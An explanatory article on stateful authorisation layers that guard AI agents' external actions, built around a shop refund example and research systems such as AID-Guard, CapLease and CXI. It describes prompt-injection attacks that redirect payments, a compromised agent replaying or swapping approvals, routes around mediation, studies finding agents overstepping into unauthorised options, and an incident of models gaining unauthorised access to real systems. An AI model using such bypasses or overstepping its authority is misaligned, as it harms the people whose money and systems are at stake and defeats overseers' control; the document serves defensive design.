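# Stateful authorisation of AI agent actions when the agent may be compromised and outcomes may be unknown

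## From an agent's proposal to an external effect

Stateful authorisation controls what an AI agent can do to the outside world. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next steps and calls tools to carry them out. For example, it may read a mailbox, look up an order and then request a payment. An ordinary access check only approves or refuses a request when it arrives. A stateful system also keeps a lasting record of each approval, counts how often the agent's requests have used that approval, and leaves the record open until the outcome is settled. Most of the systems built for this date from 2026 and are research prototypes, but the problems they address and most of their components are decades older.

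### The parties and the refund

The *user* is the person or policy owner who can approve an action. The *proposer* is the AI agent and any subagents it hands work to; it suggests actions but has no authority to carry them out. The *authorisation layer* is trusted software between the proposer and the outside world. It decides whether a proposed action may go ahead and records how each approval is used. The *provider* is the outside service that does the work, such as a payment company, and an *effect* is a lasting change at the provider.

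Take a manager at an online shop who approves a single $500 refund to a customer, Ana Ruiz. If nothing goes wrong, events run like this:

1. The agent reads Ruiz's complaint and proposes the refund.
2. The manager sees the amount and the recipient, and approves the refund once.
3. The authorisation layer writes to its database that it has set aside that one use. This record is the *reservation*.
4. The layer sends the request to the payment provider.
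5. The provider makes the payment lasting. This is the *commit*.
6. The provider's reply comes back and the layer closes the record.

Some everyday words have narrower meanings here. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses *authority* for the whole range of resources a party may reach and effects it may produce, and *permission* for one specific allowed operation. A *grant* passes part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. For example, the manager's authority might cover every refund the shop makes, her grant might let the agent handle complaints, and her approval covers one $500 refund to Ruiz. The agent can have access to a refund tool without being allowed to issue a particular refund.

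### Four ways a correct approval goes wrong

In each of the histories below the manager decided correctly, and the layer was right to accept her decision.

The request can change after she approves it. She saw Ruiz's account number, but a compromised agent, or another untrusted component that helps build the request, can replace it with somebody else's before the request leaves. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes the same kind of attack on a reimbursement email, where the attacker replaces the recipient, the attachment or the sending account just before the email service acts.

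The provider may also receive the request intact and pay, but the reply gets lost. To the shop, this looks exactly like a payment that never happened, so the agent tries again and Ruiz ends up with $1,000. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with a $500 transfer, where each attempt carries a fresh single-use token and no token is used twice. A timeout and a sensible-looking retry are enough to cause this, without any attack.

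A slow network can cause a duplicate payment that is harder to prevent. The layer stops waiting, treats the first request as failed and sends a replacement while the first is still queued, and both payments go through. Looking up the payment before sending the replacement would not help, because the first payment has not been committed yet.

The manager may also change her mind after the layer has queued the request. At 10:02 she learns that Ruiz has already had store credit and withdraws her approval, but the request queued at 10:00 still goes out at 10:05. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses the equivalent problem for files. If the owner revokes someone's access while that person is using the file, letting them finish may be unacceptable, and cutting them off at once may badly disrupt their work. Payments add a further difficulty,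 because withdrawing approval at the shop does not recall a request that has already reached the provider.

These failures can also combine. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) considers a refund started by a shop manager. The provider commits the refund, but the acknowledgement is lost, and the manager loses permission to make refunds before a replacement worker picks up the job. Sending the request again risks a duplicate refund. Treating the missing acknowledgement as a failure closes the matter too early, and dropping the job blocks a legitimate recovery. The paper therefore separates whether anyone may send a new request, which depends on current permission, from whether the old request paid, which is a question of evidence that the shop can keep investigating after the manager has lost permission.

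### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model makes it easier for an attacker to tamper with a request. Developers commonly put their own instructions and outside text into a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary separated the two. *Prompt injection* exploits the lack of such a boundary. For example, Ruiz's complaint, or a message forged in her name, might contain a hidden line telling the agent to send refunds to a different account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far,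 so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He recommends relying more on deterministic code that limits what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

David C also suggests treating the model as a *confused deputy*, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a licence to write usage statistics to files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and could not mark which one a given write relied on. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*,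 an unforgeable permission that both names a thing and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. In the agent systems, a capability covers one named action and works only for its registered holder. An agent that reads customers' mail while holding the shop's payment password is in the compiler's position, but David C says that a classical deputy can be repaired, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".

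Saltzer and Schroeder had already stated the general rule of *complete mediation*, under which a system must check that every access to every object is authorised, during recovery as well as normal operation. They added that designers should be sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check. For the refund, the system must check every request that could move the money, including one sent by a worker restarting after a crash.

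### What a lost reply leaves open

Researchers encountered the problem of lost replies long before language models, in work on *remote procedure calls*, where a program on one machine runs a procedure on another and waits for the result. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system built at Xerox and states exactly what it guaranteed. If the call returns, the procedure ran precisely once. If the caller gets an error, the procedure ran once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". The error also doesn't show whether the other machine crashed or the network failed.

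The sender had to repeat a message until it received an acknowledgement, so the receiver routinely got duplicates. Each call therefore carried an identifier with a rising sequence number. The receiving machine recorded the last number from each caller and discarded any call whose number was not higher.

The name *at-most-once* is now usual for this guarantee; Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski, in *Efficient At-Most-Once Messages Based on Synchronized Clocks*, use it for remote calls built on the detection of duplicates. Spector (1982), in *Performing Remote Operations Efficiently on a Local Computer Network*, had earlier set out a ladder running from "maybe" through "at-least-once" to "only-once", and Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* lists the three terms in the form most programmers know. Applied to the refund, when messages get lost but no machine crashes, they come to this:

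| Guarantee | Times the payment runs | What Ruiz receives |
|---|---|---|
| At-most-once | Zero or one | Nothing or $500 |
| At-least-once | One or more | $500, $1,000 or more |
| Exactly-once | One | $500 |

In Spector's analysis, a crash of the receiving machine weakens the at-least-once guarantee to "zero or more". Only the stronger of his two only-once classes survives such a crash, because it requires a receiving process that can restart from storage the crash did not destroy. A shop cannot ensure on its own that a payment company's computers meet this requirement.

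An authorisation layer aims first at the top row of the table, which is at most one effect per approval. Whether Ruiz gets her money is a separate measure, since a system that never paid anybody would also meet the first aim. At-most-once in the remote-call sense covers only a single call, but the manager approved a refund, however many calls it takes to make one. If the agent gets an error and makes a new call, that call has a new sequence number, so checking it against the table of old numbers doesn't block it.

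### Keys, transactions and checks

The usual way to tie several calls together is an *idempotency key*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Setting a delivery address to a given value is idempotent, but paying $500 is not, because each repeat pays another $500. The key is a unique label the client attaches to a request and reuses on every retry, so the provider can recognise repeats. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common web standard for these keys. It is still a draft as of October 2026, though Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and others already run their own versions. Under the draft, a provider should answer a retry of a finished request in line with the original result, reject a retry that arrives while the original is still running, and refuse a key reused with different contents. A second request for Ruiz's refund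 under the same key would then return the first payment's result and move no money.

The protection lasts only as long as the provider keeps the key. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, version 1 of its API keeps keys for at least 24 hours, after which reusing a key can start a new payment. If the outcome is still unknown by then, developers should stop retrying, with the old key or a new one, and turn to *reconciliation*, which means finding out what happened to the earlier request without sending it again.

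An *atomic transaction* is a group of changes to stored data that either all happen or all fail to happen, even if the machine crashes halfway. The layer can use one to mark the refund approval as reserved and record the outgoing request together. As Xu and colleagues point out, the layer's ledger and the outside tool generally cannot share a transaction, so the payment itself usually has to happen separately. Their system therefore records that it has admitted the action before it makes the external call.

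*Compare-and-swap* handles workers that run at the same time. In one indivisible step, it checks that a stored value is still the expected one and, if so, changes it. If two workers pick up Ruiz's refund and both try to change the approval from "unused" to "reserved", one succeeds and the other fails because the value has already changed. If the workers read and wrote the value in separate steps, both could read "unused" and both could pay.

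Finally, a fact can change between *time of check* and *time of use*, after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. For example, the layer confirms at 10:00 that the account on file is Ruiz's, someone edits the record at 10:01, and the payment goes to the new account at 10:02. The withdrawn approval is the same problem, except that the fact that changed was the manager's decision.

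### The gap between authorisation and effect

None of these devices is enough on its own. An idempotency key suppresses repeats, but if an attacker altered the first request, the key protects the altered version. If the original request and its replacement have separate keys, nothing links them, so both can result in payment. If the reservation is released because no payment has appeared, a delayed original request can still go through. A provider's receipt records a payment but not which approval it belongs to. Tong and colleagues trace all of these problems to an *authorisation-effect gap*: systems check authority when they admit a request, but the request, the provider's records, the delivery and any recovery keep changing afterwards.

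They frame the gap as two questions. Which stored authorisation state may produce an effect at the provider when workers run in parallel, replies are lost and circumstances change? And how can recovery avoid producing a second effect?

AID-Guard, a system published in August 2026, addresses both halves in a single protocol and is the main worked design below. It has three rules. At commit, the system checks again that the request is exactly the approved one and that the provider's current state still allows it. While the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and nobody can obtain new authority to replace the request. The record closes only when the provider gives a final result, or when there is both certified evidence that nothing happened and a *delivery fence*, a durable block at the provider that stops the original request from taking effect later. With the fence in place,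 the layer may either free the reservation or pass it to one *successor*, a single replacement request. If the reply to the refund request is lost, the $500 therefore stays reserved, possibly for a long while, and a second attempt has to wait until the first can no longer pay.

The third rule requires a lot from the provider, and not every provider can support it. When a provider cannot, AID-Guard leaves the refund marked as uncertain and sends nothing further, which protects the shop's money but keeps Ruiz waiting. Tong and colleagues tested the design as a Python prototype with synthetic credentials on a trusted machine, and ran limited trials with Stripe's test mode and the email service Resend. The design's guarantees also require every route to the provider to run through the layer, so that a hostile agent cannot bypass it.

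## What a compromised proposer can and cannot do

If nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, a designer has to decide how much of the agent to trust after an attack succeeds. Tong and colleagues trust none of it. They want AID-Guard's guarantees to hold even if the attacker controls the planner (the part of the agent that chooses the next step), the program around it and every subagent. The authorisation layer therefore has to stop a bad refund without relying on instructions in the prompt or the model's judgement.

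### The attacker's powers

In the shop, such an attacker can:

- propose any well-formed action, such as a $5,000 refund to a stranger
- invent details about a request, including a claim that it came from the manager
- use the ordinary login of a staff member whose account the attacker has taken over
- steal and replay the permissions and messages that AID-Guard's own components exchange, or swap one value in them for another of the same type
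- send several requests at once, hoping that two get through a check meant for one
- crash processes or suppress replies to force a recovery
- alter ordinary log files

The attacker may want a payment that nobody approved, or two payments from one approval. Tong and colleagues add two subtler aims. The attacker may try to make a spent approval usable again when the money may already have moved, or to pass off an inconsistent record as the full history.

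Attackers have recombined valid parts in this way before. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes a deployed system that signed the permissions and the request as separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The fix was a single signature covering both.

Other work on agents often assumes a weaker attacker. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, study one who can only plant text where the agent will read it, such as a hotel review or an email. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, also lets the attacker write to logs, stored memory and other agents' messages, but not tamper with the model's weights or the program that hosts it. Under the stronger assumption, the authorisation layer treats every proposal as hostile, whatever the reason the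 agent made it, so it also covers agents that overstep with no attacker present. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents useful but unauthorised options alongside a permitted way to finish the task, and frontier-level models overstepped at rates of 0.43 to 0.61.

Xu and colleagues, who built a system called CapLease, assume an attacker who can copy authorisation objects, replay confirmations and race requests, but cannot forge a user's confirmation or an entry already committed to the ledger. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), the attacker can also take over some of the checking components and sign false records with their keys, but cannot break the signature scheme.

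### What the proposer may not supply

AID-Guard uses a *manifest*, a closed list of the exact actions an approval covers, with their arguments. A model may draft the manifest, but the draft has no authority. A trusted screen shows the user every field that matters, and the user signs the manifest.

After that the agent can propose a tool call and little else. It cannot supply the identity behind the action, the source of each value, the risk decision, the status of anything the approval depends on, the provider credential, the version number of the guarded boundary, or the outcome. Trusted services determine these from registered records. Labelling a request as the manager's therefore has no effect, and Ruiz's account number must trace back to the signed manifest or a source the layer has verified.

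The ban on reporting outcomes matters most for duplicate payments. A compromised agent that has just refunded Ruiz could report that the refund failed and ask to try again, but under AID-Guard its report doesn't free the reservation.

Santos-Grueiro uses the term *authority laundering* for the general danger that text meant only as evidence ends up selecting or approving an action. For example, the word "approved" in a complaint might end up in a field meant to record the manager's decision. His system also tracks influence, which is harder to see than copied text. If a line in the complaint led the model to pick a refund tool, the system treats the choice as the attacker's, even if the tool's name came from a trusted list.

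A compromised agent can still do harm. AID-Guard's claims exclude denial of service and side channels, so the agent can refuse to work or flood the authorisation layer with useless requests. It can also submit an approved refund at a bad moment, as long as the approval and its conditions still hold.

### The trusted parts and how they fail

If the agent is not trusted, other components must be. The table applies Tong and colleagues' account of those components to the refund.

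| Trusted part | Its job | If an attacker controls it or it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Review screen and the key that signs manifests | Show the manager what she is approving and record her decision | She may sign something other than what she saw, or the attacker may sign for her |
| Gateway and context services | Put requests into a standard form; look up identity, provenance and policy | A wrong identity or a wrong source can pass the later checks |
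| Approval database and clock | Record which approvals are unused, reserved or spent | A spent approval can look unused; if the records are missing, AID-Guard refuses to proceed |
| Adapter holding the provider credential | Send exactly the approved request | The attacker can make any payment the credential allows |
| Provider, and the keys that certify its results | Recognise repeats and report what happened | A false certificate that nothing happened can open the way to a second payment |

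AID-Guard uses separate keys for separate jobs to limit the damage a thief could do with any one of them. A thief with the key that confirms the manager's presence could fake that confirmation but could not sign a new manifest. The key that signs capabilities is even less useful by itself, because the adapter also requires a matching entry in the database. It is unclear how well this separation would work in practice, because the prototype ran on a trusted machine and the guarantees exclude a compromised host.

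Xu and colleagues count wrong metadata about an action and a ledger restored to an earlier state as failures of the trusted base. They also include a duplicated confirmation, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the manager's browser resends her click after a network error. If the confirmation service gives the second message a new identifier, her one decision becomes two approvals, and every later check will correctly let both refunds through.

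The approval itself can also be wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that the policy faithfully expresses what the user wants, and treats any unsafe action the policy permits as out of scope. In Bucci and colleagues' threat model, by contrast, the infrastructure works as designed and nobody has broken in, but the authority has outlasted its purpose or never matched the person's intent. AID-Guard can catch some of these cases, such as when the manager withdraws her approval before the layer submits the request, but not a refund that she approved by mistake.

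### Every route to the payment

These checks protect the shop only if the attacker cannot bypass them. Tong and colleagues therefore require every credential, address, process or connection that can produce the payment to lead through the guarded adapter or an equivalent check built into the tool. This condition, which they call *deployment closure*, applies Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation to the whole deployment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, so the agent also has to run in isolation.

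In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can become an action. By their analysis, five of these bypass every control placed outside the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and the network. An agent can have a tool open a file or connection directly, pass a request to a local helper program, hand a job to a scheduler, or leave a process running after the approved call has ended. In the fifth route, a tool server sends a request back into the agent program.

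They also ran 15 test actions, covering four of the routes, against real products. An agent program's own permission checks and a Microsoft gateway, switched on together, checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked in every run. A kernel-level control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls.

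In AID-Guard, the adapter holds the provider credential and the agent never receives it. If the payment company rejects requests without that credential, an unchecked connection cannot harm the shop, so AID-Guard does not have to watch everything the agent does. The remaining danger is a forgotten copy of the credential or an address that accepts requests without one. *AgentKernel* (2026) likewise treats mediation as incomplete if the agent keeps its own credentials outside the guarded interfaces. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists other routes a gate must cover, including retries, alternate credentials and background workers. It reports that its research interface fails this requirement if a hostile party holds the access token.

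Tong and colleagues drew up an inventory of 39 items for their prototype and checked each one mechanically. The inventory includes connections over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools.

| Kind of item | Items | Present and guarded | Confirmed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where the agent might obtain a credential | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Provider addresses, including aliases and redirects | 6 | 6 | 0 |
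| Types of MCP connection | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Process and network routes | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Types of MCP operation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Background and administrative routes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Alternative names for the same resource | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 20 | 19 |

No item failed. In separate tests, the provider address and the installed credential were replaced, and no request reached the provider in either test.

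In an unguarded control, a separate process that the agent could not access used the test credential to make the same change at the provider without going through AID-Guard. The change succeeded. The guarantee would no longer have applied if the agent had been able to use that process.

The guarantee assumes that the adapter is on every route, so it does not hold if one is omitted. A payment made through an omitted route has no approval and uses up no reservation. AID-Guard's records could then correctly show one payment for one approval while Ruiz receives $1,000. The 39 passes show that the prototype matched its list, but the software does not search for routes missing from the list. Whoever maintains the deployment has to find them, and also has to update the boundary's version number whenever a credential, address or process changes.

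Such lists can be badly wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that all 123 paths were mediated, after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which only 43 were mediated. Operators can also believe a route is closed when it is open. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, a misconfiguration left cybersecurity tests connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

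One way to depend less on a perfect list is to put the check where the action happens. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes its author's own system, in which the component that carries out actions accepts only calls with a signed decision attached. It reports that this component rejected all 10,000 direct calls and all 10,000 calls made through a different software library. It also reports coverage of 0.9987 with bypass attempts switched on. By the paper's own definition of coverage, about 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid decision, which is hard to reconcile with the perfect rejection record.

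The operating system can also close the alternatives. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) does this for network traffic with two kernel-enforced routes that make requests pass through an external gate called SoundGate. Shared files, shared memory and local messages between processes need separate restrictions. For a refund, network control blocks the most obvious way around the gate, but a local program that already holds the payment credential could still issue the refund for the agent.

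### Safety tests at three levels of control

Tong and colleagues tested AID-Guard's admission checks on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools, and the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The agent's tool calls change the simulated environment, so testers can check whether an attack took effect or the agent only proposed the action.

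In the mildest test, *natural injection*, the attacker could only plant text. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 Max, each ran 144 episodes covering banking, Slack, travel and office work. The second test used 44 attacks for which AgentDojo defines a complete sequence of calls. It gave four models each sequence and asked them to produce the calls. The third test used no model and submitted the same 44 sequences directly, as a fully compromised proposer would.

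| Test | Unsafe effects without AID-Guard | With AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Natural injection, DeepSeek | 1 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Natural injection, Qwen | 7 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Forced sequences, four models | 98 of 176 | 0 of 176 |
| Direct submission, no model | 44 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

The natural test provides little evidence about AID-Guard, because the unprotected models rarely fell for the attacks. DeepSeek proposed a dangerous action in 10 episodes and Qwen in 14, and most of those proposals led to no harm. The 95% interval for the reduction in unsafe effects included zero for both models. In the guarded runs, AID-Guard rejected 41 of 53 dangerous calls. The other 12 were read-only calls that the manifest also allowed, and none of them completed an attack.

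Natural tests also call for caution because Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack texts often make defences look stronger than they are against an attacker who adapts the text. Direct submission avoids this problem, since no wording has to persuade a model. However, the 44 sequences are also fixed, and a real attacker could look for a harmful sequence that the manifest permits.

The direct test is the most informative of the three. Tong and colleagues paired each attack with a legitimate action, so a layer that refused everything would have failed half the test. AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 legitimate actions.

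Tong and colleagues built the manifests, however, from the benchmark's own reference answers, down to the arguments of each call. AID-Guard therefore had a correct list of permitted actions before the attack began. The test measured whether it enforced a correct approval, and the perfect score is good evidence that these attacks exploited no flaw in the admission code. The test did not measure whether a person or program could write an equally good manifest for a new task. Even though the exact manifests came from the reference answers, they stopped the agents from completing many of their ordinary tasks. The simulated tools also did not exercise AID-Guard's recovery from lost replies, which Tong and colleagues tested separately.

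### How the other defences compare

Tong and colleagues ran three other defences on the 44 forced sequences with Qwen. *Spotlighting* marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. *CaMeL* works out the permitted steps from the user's request and restricts where untrusted data may flow. *Progent* checks each call against rules about tool names and arguments. Without protection, 42 of the 44 attacks produced unsafe effects, compared with 38 with CaMeL, 29 with Spotlighting, 14 with Progent and none with AID-Guard.

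These figures are a poor guide to how the defences rank in ordinary use. The defences all ran through a common adapter, in a test that directly asked the model to produce the attack. Spotlighting and CaMeL both rely on a difference between what the user requested and what the agent read, and a direct request for the attack probably removes most of that difference. When Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against planted text that adapted to each one, CaMeL was the most effective overall, though it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. That result is hard to reconcile with 38 failures out of 44 unless the two tests measure different things.

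Spotlighting matched AID-Guard on natural attacks, with 0 unsafe effects in 144 DeepSeek episodes, and didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. That comparison can't show which system is better either, because unprotected DeepSeek had only one unsafe effect. The case for AID-Guard rests on the direct test, where the model's ability to recognise an attack doesn't matter.

Outside a benchmark, the attacker may also be able to influence the manifest before anyone signs it. Ma and colleagues found that undefended agents were most vulnerable when the user let outside material determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Nobody can write an exact manifest for that request without first reading the list. If the agent drafts the manifest, a hidden line in the list may cause it to add a refund, and the manager then has to notice the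 extra entry on the review screen. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who face too many confirmations will grant broad authority to stop the interruptions. With that authority, a compromised proposer could do far more harm than one $500 refund.

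## Tying an approval to one exact action

The manager has approved one $500 refund to Ana Ruiz. When a refund request arrives later, the authorisation layer must determine whether it is for that refund. If it treats two different refunds as the same, an attacker can use the approval for a refund to somebody else's account. If it treats two descriptions of the same refund as different, it may reject a legitimate request or fail to detect that it has already paid the refund.

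### Putting a request into standard form

An agent can write the same request in many ways. It can put the amount before or after the recipient, add spaces, or identify Ruiz by either her email address or her customer number. A comparison of the raw text would treat these as different requests.

Part of the problem has a standard solution. AID-Guard writes requests in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and applies RFC 8785, a published set of rules that fixes details such as field order and spacing so that a given piece of JSON can be written in only one way. AID-Guard then computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the text does. It also rejects any field that the request format does not declare, so an attacker cannot add one.

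These rules cannot connect an email address with a customer number, because that link exists only in the shop's records. Xu and colleagues therefore give CapLease separate rules for each tool. These should convert calls with the same effect to the same form, while keeping calls distinct if they differ in a way that matters for security. CapLease rejects ambiguous calls. For example, if the shop had two customers called Ana Ruiz, it would reject a call that gave only that name.

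They tested the rules on 648 held-out pairs of calls to 27 high-risk tools. The two calls had the same effect in half of the pairs and different effects in the other half. The tool-specific rules cut the share of equivalent pairs whose calls received different identities from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 of 324 pairs to about three. No two calls with different effects received the same identity. This is encouraging, but zero errors in 324 pairs is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 1%, and an attacker who can search for such an error needs to find only one.

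*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, proves that every protected call has used up a permit issued earlier in the same task for exactly that operation and those arguments. It does not judge whether two actions are equivalent, so the same content under a new internal reference needs a new approval. This removes the risk of matching an action to the wrong approval, but people have to approve more often. The proof assumes that the component issuing permits is trustworthy and that no call can bypass the check.

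### The identity of an action and its approval

Once a call is in standard form, CapLease can give it an identity:

σ = (user, operation, arguments, resource)

For the refund, the parts might be:

| Part of σ | Value for the refund |
|---|---|
| User | The manager, whose authority the refund relies on |
| Operation | Digest of "issue refund" in standard form |
| Arguments | Digest of all the arguments: Ruiz's account, $500, the order number |
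| Resource | The shop's account at the payment company |

If an attacker changes the account number or the amount, the digest of the arguments changes and so does σ, so the approval for the original refund no longer matches.

The identity of the action does not show how many times the manager approved it. She might deliberately give Ruiz a second refund with identical details, which would have the same σ as the first. CapLease therefore defines an approval as:

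α = (σ, confirmation event, budget)

The confirmation event is the manager's authenticated click, and the budget is the number of times the action may happen. If the system numbers her click 81, the approval is (σ, 81, 1). A second deliberate refund needs a second click and so has a different α, while a retry of the first refund keeps the same α. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) makes the same distinction with an operation identifier, which stays the same when the agent repeats a request and changes for a new effect.

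Xu and colleagues deliberately keep some details out of σ and put them in a separate *execution context*: the agent that carries out the action, its session, its task, and the current versions of the policy and tool description. These details limit who may use the approval and where, but changing them does not create another approval. If σ included the session, an agent could get a new identity for the same refund just by restarting.

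### What the user sees and signs

An exact match is useful only if the manager approved what she thought she was approving. In AID-Guard, she reads a manifest on a trusted review screen and then signs it. Each entry refers to an *operation contract*, which the system's maintainers write in advance. The contract fixes how to encode the request, how to find the account or file it affects, and what the provider must check before acting. A later request must match the approved effects exactly once. Tong and colleagues ask the manager to judge only the resulting actions and their limits, not the contracts themselves.

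The review screen has to build its text from the request itself, because a compromised agent could describe a harmful request as a routine one. European rules for remote payments already require something similar. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must stop working if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its gateway puts the call into a standard form, builds an approval card from that form, and later executes only the stored call.

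Fifteen language models, acting as automated approvers, received either this card or the agent's own description. In one case, the user had asked for a report to go to their boss, and the compromised agent added another recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card. The card raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how well a busy manager would read the card.

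The approver must then produce a signature that others can check. A *passkey* is a signing key on the user's device, which the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. Normally a website sends the device a random challenge to sign. Kodathala and colleagues make the challenge depend on the digest of the action, so an ordinary passkey signature also covers the action.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a common format for such signatures. The approver signs a record containing the digest of the action, the exact version of the policy, a one-time number and an expiry time. In the recommended form, only the approver holds the key, so the company that runs the approval service cannot forge the signature. An auditor can check the resulting receipt without contacting that company. The draft also bars whoever proposed an action from approving it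 and has approvers sign their refusals.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the approver saw the right action, because a passkey device signs the challenge without displaying the action it represents. Schrock calls a mismatch between the displayed action and the signed one the gravest risk in the protocol. His draft requires the signing program to build its display from the exact data it hashed. For the most valuable actions, the amount and the beneficiary must also appear on a second display that the approval company does not control. Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a second device, but they compared it with a card that trusted code had drawn on the agent's machine. A second device should help more when an attacker controls that machine.

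If the approval company alone decides which keys belong to which people, it can also produce a false approval without forging anything, by registering its own key under the manager's name. Schrock therefore wants the shop to sign the list of approvers itself, or at least to countersign each new key. He also recommends reserving signatures for rare, high-risk actions and watching for approvers who sign too quickly to have read the request.

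Some approvals are meant to cover more than one exact action. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a person can sign a *mandate* that limits which services an agent may use and what it may do there. Each request then carries one mark showing that the agent is acting within its mandate and another showing that a person approved this specific action. The second mark comes with the person's signature, so a provider can require it for a refund but accept the mandate alone for a balance enquiry.

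### Why each argument needs a trusted origin

Often the manager cannot fix every value in advance. If she approves a refund for "the order in Ruiz's complaint", something has to read the order number from an email that an attacker may have written. The refund request can be correctly formatted and still contain a value the attacker chose.

Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) checks where each value came from just before the action takes place. It has six steps, which for the refund would be:

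1. Put the proposed refund into standard form and start a record of this one action. Santos-Grueiro calls the record an action manifest, although it covers a single call and not a list.
2. Check that each protected field, such as the recipient or the approval status, has a value from a source allowed to supply that field.
3. Check that the effect the provider will produce is one that trusted code has authorised.
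4. Check that this call may happen now, given the limits on retries, timing and batches.
5. Use up the capability for this action and receive a *lease*, which permits its execution.
6. Carry out the refund through the guarded route only.

The second step treats fields separately because the same text can be harmless in one and dangerous in another. An account number from the complaint can appear in a note to the accounts team, but it must not be used as the recipient of the refund. If the agent needs a fact from untrusted text, trusted code can approve it through a *typed release*, which is valid for one field only. For example, the code could look up the order number given in the complaint, confirm that the order belongs to Ruiz, and release the number for the order field but not for any other field, such as the approval status.

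The third step matters most when the provider interprets the request as instructions. A software patch can have different effects on different versions of a program, so CXI authorises the resulting change to the files, not just the text of the patch. The fourth step covers a danger that checking the arguments would miss. For example, a hidden instruction in a complaint could cause the agent to send a refund request five times, even though every value in the request is legitimate.

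Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with an ordinary format check on 192 fixed cases. The format check admitted every legitimate action, but unauthorised execution occurred in every case. CXI also admitted every legitimate action and prevented all the unauthorised ones. He then tried partial versions on 20 attacks:

| Version | Attacks rejected |
|---|---|
| Checks based on where arguments came from | 12 of 20 |
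| Permissions for each field, with no record of calls | 10 of 20 |
| A record of calls, with no check on fields | 8 of 20 |
| Full CXI | 20 of 20 |

Full CXI and the version that checked where arguments came from also allowed all six legitimate actions in the test. The attacks were designed to exercise the different checks, so the scores show that the checks catch different failures but don't measure how often those failures occur.

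Agents using CXI safely completed 231 of 400 live programming tasks, and no unauthorised action took effect in any of the 400. In 73 tasks, the system could not parse the agent's output, and in 61, CXI did not authorise the effect. In the remaining 35, the authorised action went ahead but did not solve the task, so an action may not be useful even when every value in it has a correct origin.

### When the trusted description is wrong

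All of these checks work only if someone has described the tools correctly. When Santos-Grueiro audited his own policies for 24 types of action, covering 149 fields, he found 18 problems, nine of them serious. In some cases, the policy had treated content that could change a system's behaviour as plain data.

To measure how much such mistakes matter, Xu and colleagues took 9,584 security cases that CapLease and its upstream check had handled without an unsafe execution, and introduced one kind of error at a time.

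| Error in the trusted information | Unsafe cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9,584 | 0% |
| A tool that changes something marked as read-only | 9,302 of 9,584 | 97.1% |
| Outside text treated as coming from the user | 9,020 of 9,584 | 94.1% |
| The organisation's policy left out | 141 of 9,584 | 1.5% |

The first error is so damaging because the upstream check lets read-only tools through without approval. If someone labels the refund tool as a balance lookup, the system won't request the manager's approval, so its ability to match an approval to the exact request doesn't help.

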